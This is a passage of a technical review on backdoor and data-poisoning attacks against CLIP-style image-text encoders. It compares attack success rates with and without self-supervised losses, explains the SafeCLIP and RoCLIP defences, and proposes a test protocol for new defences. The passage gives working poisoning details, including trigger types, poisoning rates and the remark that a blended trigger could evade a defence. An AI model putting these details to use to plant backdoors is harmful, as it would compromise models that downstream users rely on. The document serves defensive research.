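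Three of the four backdoors still worked on about 90% of images or more. The label-consistent attack, which leaves the captions true, failed completely. Self-supervision may not be the reason, because Verma and colleagues' label-consistent attack reached an ASR of 88.01% on a combined-loss model, almost the same as the 88.27% on their contrastive-only one.

Both groups trained a ResNet-50 for up to 64 epochs in batches of 128 and put a noise patch on about 0.05% of the pairs. Verma and colleagues used CC6M instead of CC3M, so they poisoned 3,000 pairs instead of 1,500, and their learning rate was twice as high (0.001 against 0.0005).

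One possible explanation is that in a label-consistent attack the picture does show a banana, so the encoder can use either the banana or the patch to match the picture to its caption. Self-supervision may have helped Bansal and colleagues' encoder recognise bananas well enough that the patch added little. With more patched pictures and a higher learning rate, the patch may have become useful enough to learn. This is a guess, and each figure comes from a single model. In any case, a developer shouldn't count on the protection, and an attacker who expected it could use a blended trigger instead.

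The choice also depends on how self-supervision affects accuracy, and the two papers disagree about that. Self-supervision lowered accuracy in three of Bansal and colleagues' four comparisons, and by 1.3 percentage points on average, while Verma and colleagues saw a gain in models trained from scratch. If a developer's own recipe behaves like Bansal and colleagues', leaving self-supervision out shouldn't lower zero-shot accuracy, so the advice is easy to follow. A small trial run on the developer's own data would be a better guide than either paper.

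### Defences that use self-supervision during pretraining

Developers can also try to stop the model from learning the backdoor during pretraining, but this is hard because so few poisoned pairs are enough to plant one. Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method that looks for poisoned examples in the training data and then trains the model to get them wrong. It found 65% of the BadNet pairs, but the roughly 530 it missed were enough to give the final model an ASR of 99.89%. It found only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs.

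SafeCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) introduced in *Better Safe than Sorry*, separates suspect pairs much more thoroughly, and self-supervision is central to how it does this. It works in five steps:

1. For five passes, train each encoder on its own with a self-supervised loss. The encoders group similar pictures and similar captions, but nothing links a picture to its caption. A triggered truck should end up near other trucks and a banana caption near other banana captions.
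2. Make one pass through all the pairs with the image-text contrastive loss, at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This brings the large groups of matching pictures and captions together, but is too gentle to teach the model the poisoned pairs.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of every pair and fit two overlapping bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set, and the rest form the risky set.
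4. Train on the safe set with the image-text contrastive loss, using altered images and captions, and on the risky set with the self-supervised loss alone.
5. After each pass, score the pairs again and let the safe set grow by one percentage point of the data.

The loss in the main stage is therefore

$$L_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = L_{\text{image-text}}(\text{safe set}) + L_{\text{unimodal}}(\text{risky set})$$

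With one million CC3M pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data, and its poisoning rate was 0.000375%, down from 0.05%. After 64 passes, about 80% of the data had entered the safe set, and the attack success rate was still 0%.

The second step is sensitive to the number of gentle passes. Yang and colleagues tested it against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker gives a specific picture false captions instead of using a trigger. Without a gentle pass, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs got into the safe set. One pass cut this to 0.09%, but two passes cut it only to 6.8%.

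SafeCLIP also changes the self-supervised loss. All images with the same patch look alike to some extent, so an ordinary self-supervised loss can pull them into a tight group. To prevent this, SafeCLIP keeps a pool of recent embeddings and replaces each image's embedding $x_j$ with its nearest neighbour in the pool, $\text{NN}(x_j)$:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle \text{NN}(x_j),\tilde{x}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \text{NN}(x_j),\tilde{x}_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

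Captions are handled the same way. With the pool, the altered copy of a patched truck picture has to match a similar picture, which probably has no patch. Removing the pool raised the success rate of targeted poisoning from 0% to between 12.5% and 25%, depending on the dataset. This fits the idea that ordinary self-supervision rewards an encoder for recognising the trigger, though the attack in this test had no trigger and the rates seem to be based on only 16 target pictures.

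*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, proposed RoCLIP, which has no self-supervised loss. Every few passes, RoCLIP matches each image to the most similar caption in a large random pool instead of its own caption. If a picture of a truck has a caption about a banana, the pool will usually contain a better one. On one million image-caption pairs, RoCLIP lowered the ASR of a patch trigger from 78% to 0%.

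| Pretraining on CC3M | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | Warped | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 58.3 | 100 | 96 | 19.4 |
| RoCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| SafeCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 18.2 |

*ASR for four attacks and zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, from the SafeCLIP paper.*

Both defences stop the attacks almost completely, but RoCLIP loses most of its accuracy on ImageNet. The comparison is a little unfair to RoCLIP, which trained for 24 passes instead of 48 because longer training makes it more vulnerable. SafeCLIP loses about one percentage point on ImageNet and gains about one on average over ten datasets. It adds about 30% to the training time.

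Part of RoCLIP's protection comes from altering the images and captions during image-text training. In a small test with 100,000 pairs, this alone cut the ASR from 42.3% to 0.33% and made the image features more useful. However, the trigger was always in the top left corner, where random cropping would often remove it, and the backdoor was weak to begin with. The test is worth repeating with a blended trigger and more poisoned pairs.

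SafeCLIP's success is consistent with Verma and colleagues' finding because the two recipes treat poisoned pairs differently. In combined-loss pretraining, every pair gets both losses from the start, so the model learns to link the trigger with "banana" while self-supervision trains it to recognise the trigger. In SafeCLIP, a suspect pair gets only the self-supervised loss, which doesn't link images to captions. Yang and colleagues warn that pretraining on poisoned data with CleanCLIP's losses can increase the ASR, because self-supervision groups the triggered images and the contrastive loss can then link the whole group to the target caption. Bansal and colleagues' run didn't show such an increase, but its ASRs were mostly near 100% already.

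When 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, SafeCLIP failed to separate most of them from the clean pairs after the warm-up. Yang and colleagues tested it on at most three million pairs, far fewer than commercial encoders use, and didn't try to clean a model in which the defence had failed. A backdoor that got past SafeCLIP might be as hard to remove as one in an ordinary combined-loss model, since the model would have trained on many of the triggered images with self-supervision.

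Even so, SafeCLIP is a good reason not to treat this advice as a general rule. A developer who is willing to change the training procedure may do better to use self-supervision to isolate suspect pairs than to leave it out and try to clean the model later.

### Which encoders does the question affect?

Efforts to add self-supervision to CLIP date back to 2021. SLIP adds it only for images, while DeCLIP adds it for both images and text. DeCLIP matches altered versions of each image without using mismatched examples, and it trains the text encoder to fill in missing words.

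A more recent example is SigLIP 2, a family of encoders from Google DeepMind. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe a recipe that adds its losses in stages. For the first 80% of training, the model learns from SigLIP's yes-or-no matching loss and from a temporary text decoder that writes captions and locates objects. Two self-supervised losses then join in, both for images only:

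- **Self-distillation.** A "student" encoder sees small crops of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" that sees the whole picture. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student.
- **Masked prediction.** The student sees a picture with half of its squares hidden and learns to match the teacher's features for the hidden squares.

SigLIP 2 models are not all trained with the same losses, so a user would need to know which variant they have. Tschannen and colleagues leave both self-supervised losses out of the NaFlex variants, which accept pictures of different shapes. The smallest models with a fixed picture size finish training with a further four billion examples on the matching loss alone.

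This recipe also shows what a developer might give up by following the advice. The self-supervised losses are mainly meant to improve the features for each part of an image, which help with tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet measures little of this. It also rose, from 80.5% for SigLIP to 82.5% for SigLIP 2 in the large model at the same resolution, but the data and several losses changed too, so the gain can't be credited to self-supervision alone.

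It is hard to predict how easily a backdoor could be cleaned out of SigLIP 2, because the cleaning experiments discussed so far include the original SigLIP but not SigLIP 2. Verma and colleagues' results are some reason for concern, because SigLIP 2 uses vision transformers and would apply self-supervision to any triggered images in its data. But the small crop given to the student will often leave out a trigger patch that is in the teacher's view. Training the student to match the teacher anyway might make the encoder less dependent on the patch. A blended trigger would appear in every crop, so the same training might make the encoder more dependent on it.

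Scale adds to the uncertainty. SigLIP 2 trains on 40 billion examples from a collection with 12 billion captions, so each pair appears about three times on average, compared with 64 times in the training of Verma and colleagues' models. A poisoned pair would have far fewer chances to influence the model.

The staged recipe adds the self-supervised losses to a checkpoint trained without them, so a developer could keep that checkpoint in case the final model needs cleaning.

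### What can a user of a downloaded encoder do?

The safest step is to get the encoder from its original developer, because users can't tell from a published recipe which losses an attacker may have used to poison a copy. The original could still contain a backdoor from its web data, but users avoid any that someone added later.

If a model is known to have been pretrained with only the contrastive loss, cleaning is a reasonable precaution. The user can run CleanCLIP on trusted pairs and keep the final checkpoint, but should expect some loss of accuracy with a vision transformer or a strong public model. If pretraining also included self-supervision, it makes sense to clean for longer and try one of the newer methods, though their developers haven't shown that they work on models trained with both losses.

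If the recipe is unknown, the user should plan for the harder case. They may be able to make an informed guess about whether it included self-supervision by checking how well the encoder matches trusted images to altered copies of them, because an encoder trained on this task should do it unusually well for its architecture. This test is only an idea, and it would need a contrastive-only encoder of the same type for comparison. It might also miss self-supervision that an attacker used only briefly.

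A user who needs only a fixed list of classes can do better by fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled photos. When Bansal and colleagues did this with ten photos per ImageNet class, their poisoned models reached about 22% accuracy, slightly above their zero-shot accuracy, and the ASR was 0% for all four attacks. They tested only models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, and the fine-tuned models no longer accept arbitrary captions. However, the method doesn't rely on the self-supervised loss that a combined-loss model has already trained on.

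### A minimal test for new defences

Verma and colleagues ask researchers to test future defences on several pretraining objectives. The objective isn't the only thing that matters, so a useful test should vary at least four things:

| What varies | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Contrastive loss alone; combined loss with the same batch size | Separates the effect of the objective from that of the batch size |
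| Architecture | ResNet-50; ViT-B/32 | Contrastive-only training protected accuracy in one but not the other |
| Trigger | Noise patch; blended stripes; label-consistent patch | Covers an easy trigger, a structured one and one with true captions |
| Way of poisoning | Training from scratch; fine-tuning a public model | Covers poisoned web data and poisoned downloads |

The combinations require 24 backdoored models, 12 of them pretrained from scratch. A researcher could cut this to eight models, four of them from scratch, by planting all three triggers in each model and giving each trigger its own target label. Yang and colleagues poisoned a dataset in a similar way to test SafeCLIP. The two patches would need different patterns, and the researcher should check that all three backdoors work before cleaning starts. Removing one backdoor might also weaken the others, so it would be sensible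 to repeat at least one combination with a single trigger.

Researchers should tune the defence on one contrastive-only model and then use the same settings, including the stopping rule, on the other seven, because a real defender couldn't tune the defence separately for each model. A second set of results, with the defence fully tuned for each model, would show whether a failure comes from the settings or the method.

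If a defence passes, the next recipe to try is one like SigLIP 2's, with image-only self-supervision that starts late in training. A small version would be enough to test whether the timing and type of self-supervision change how easy the backdoor is to remove.
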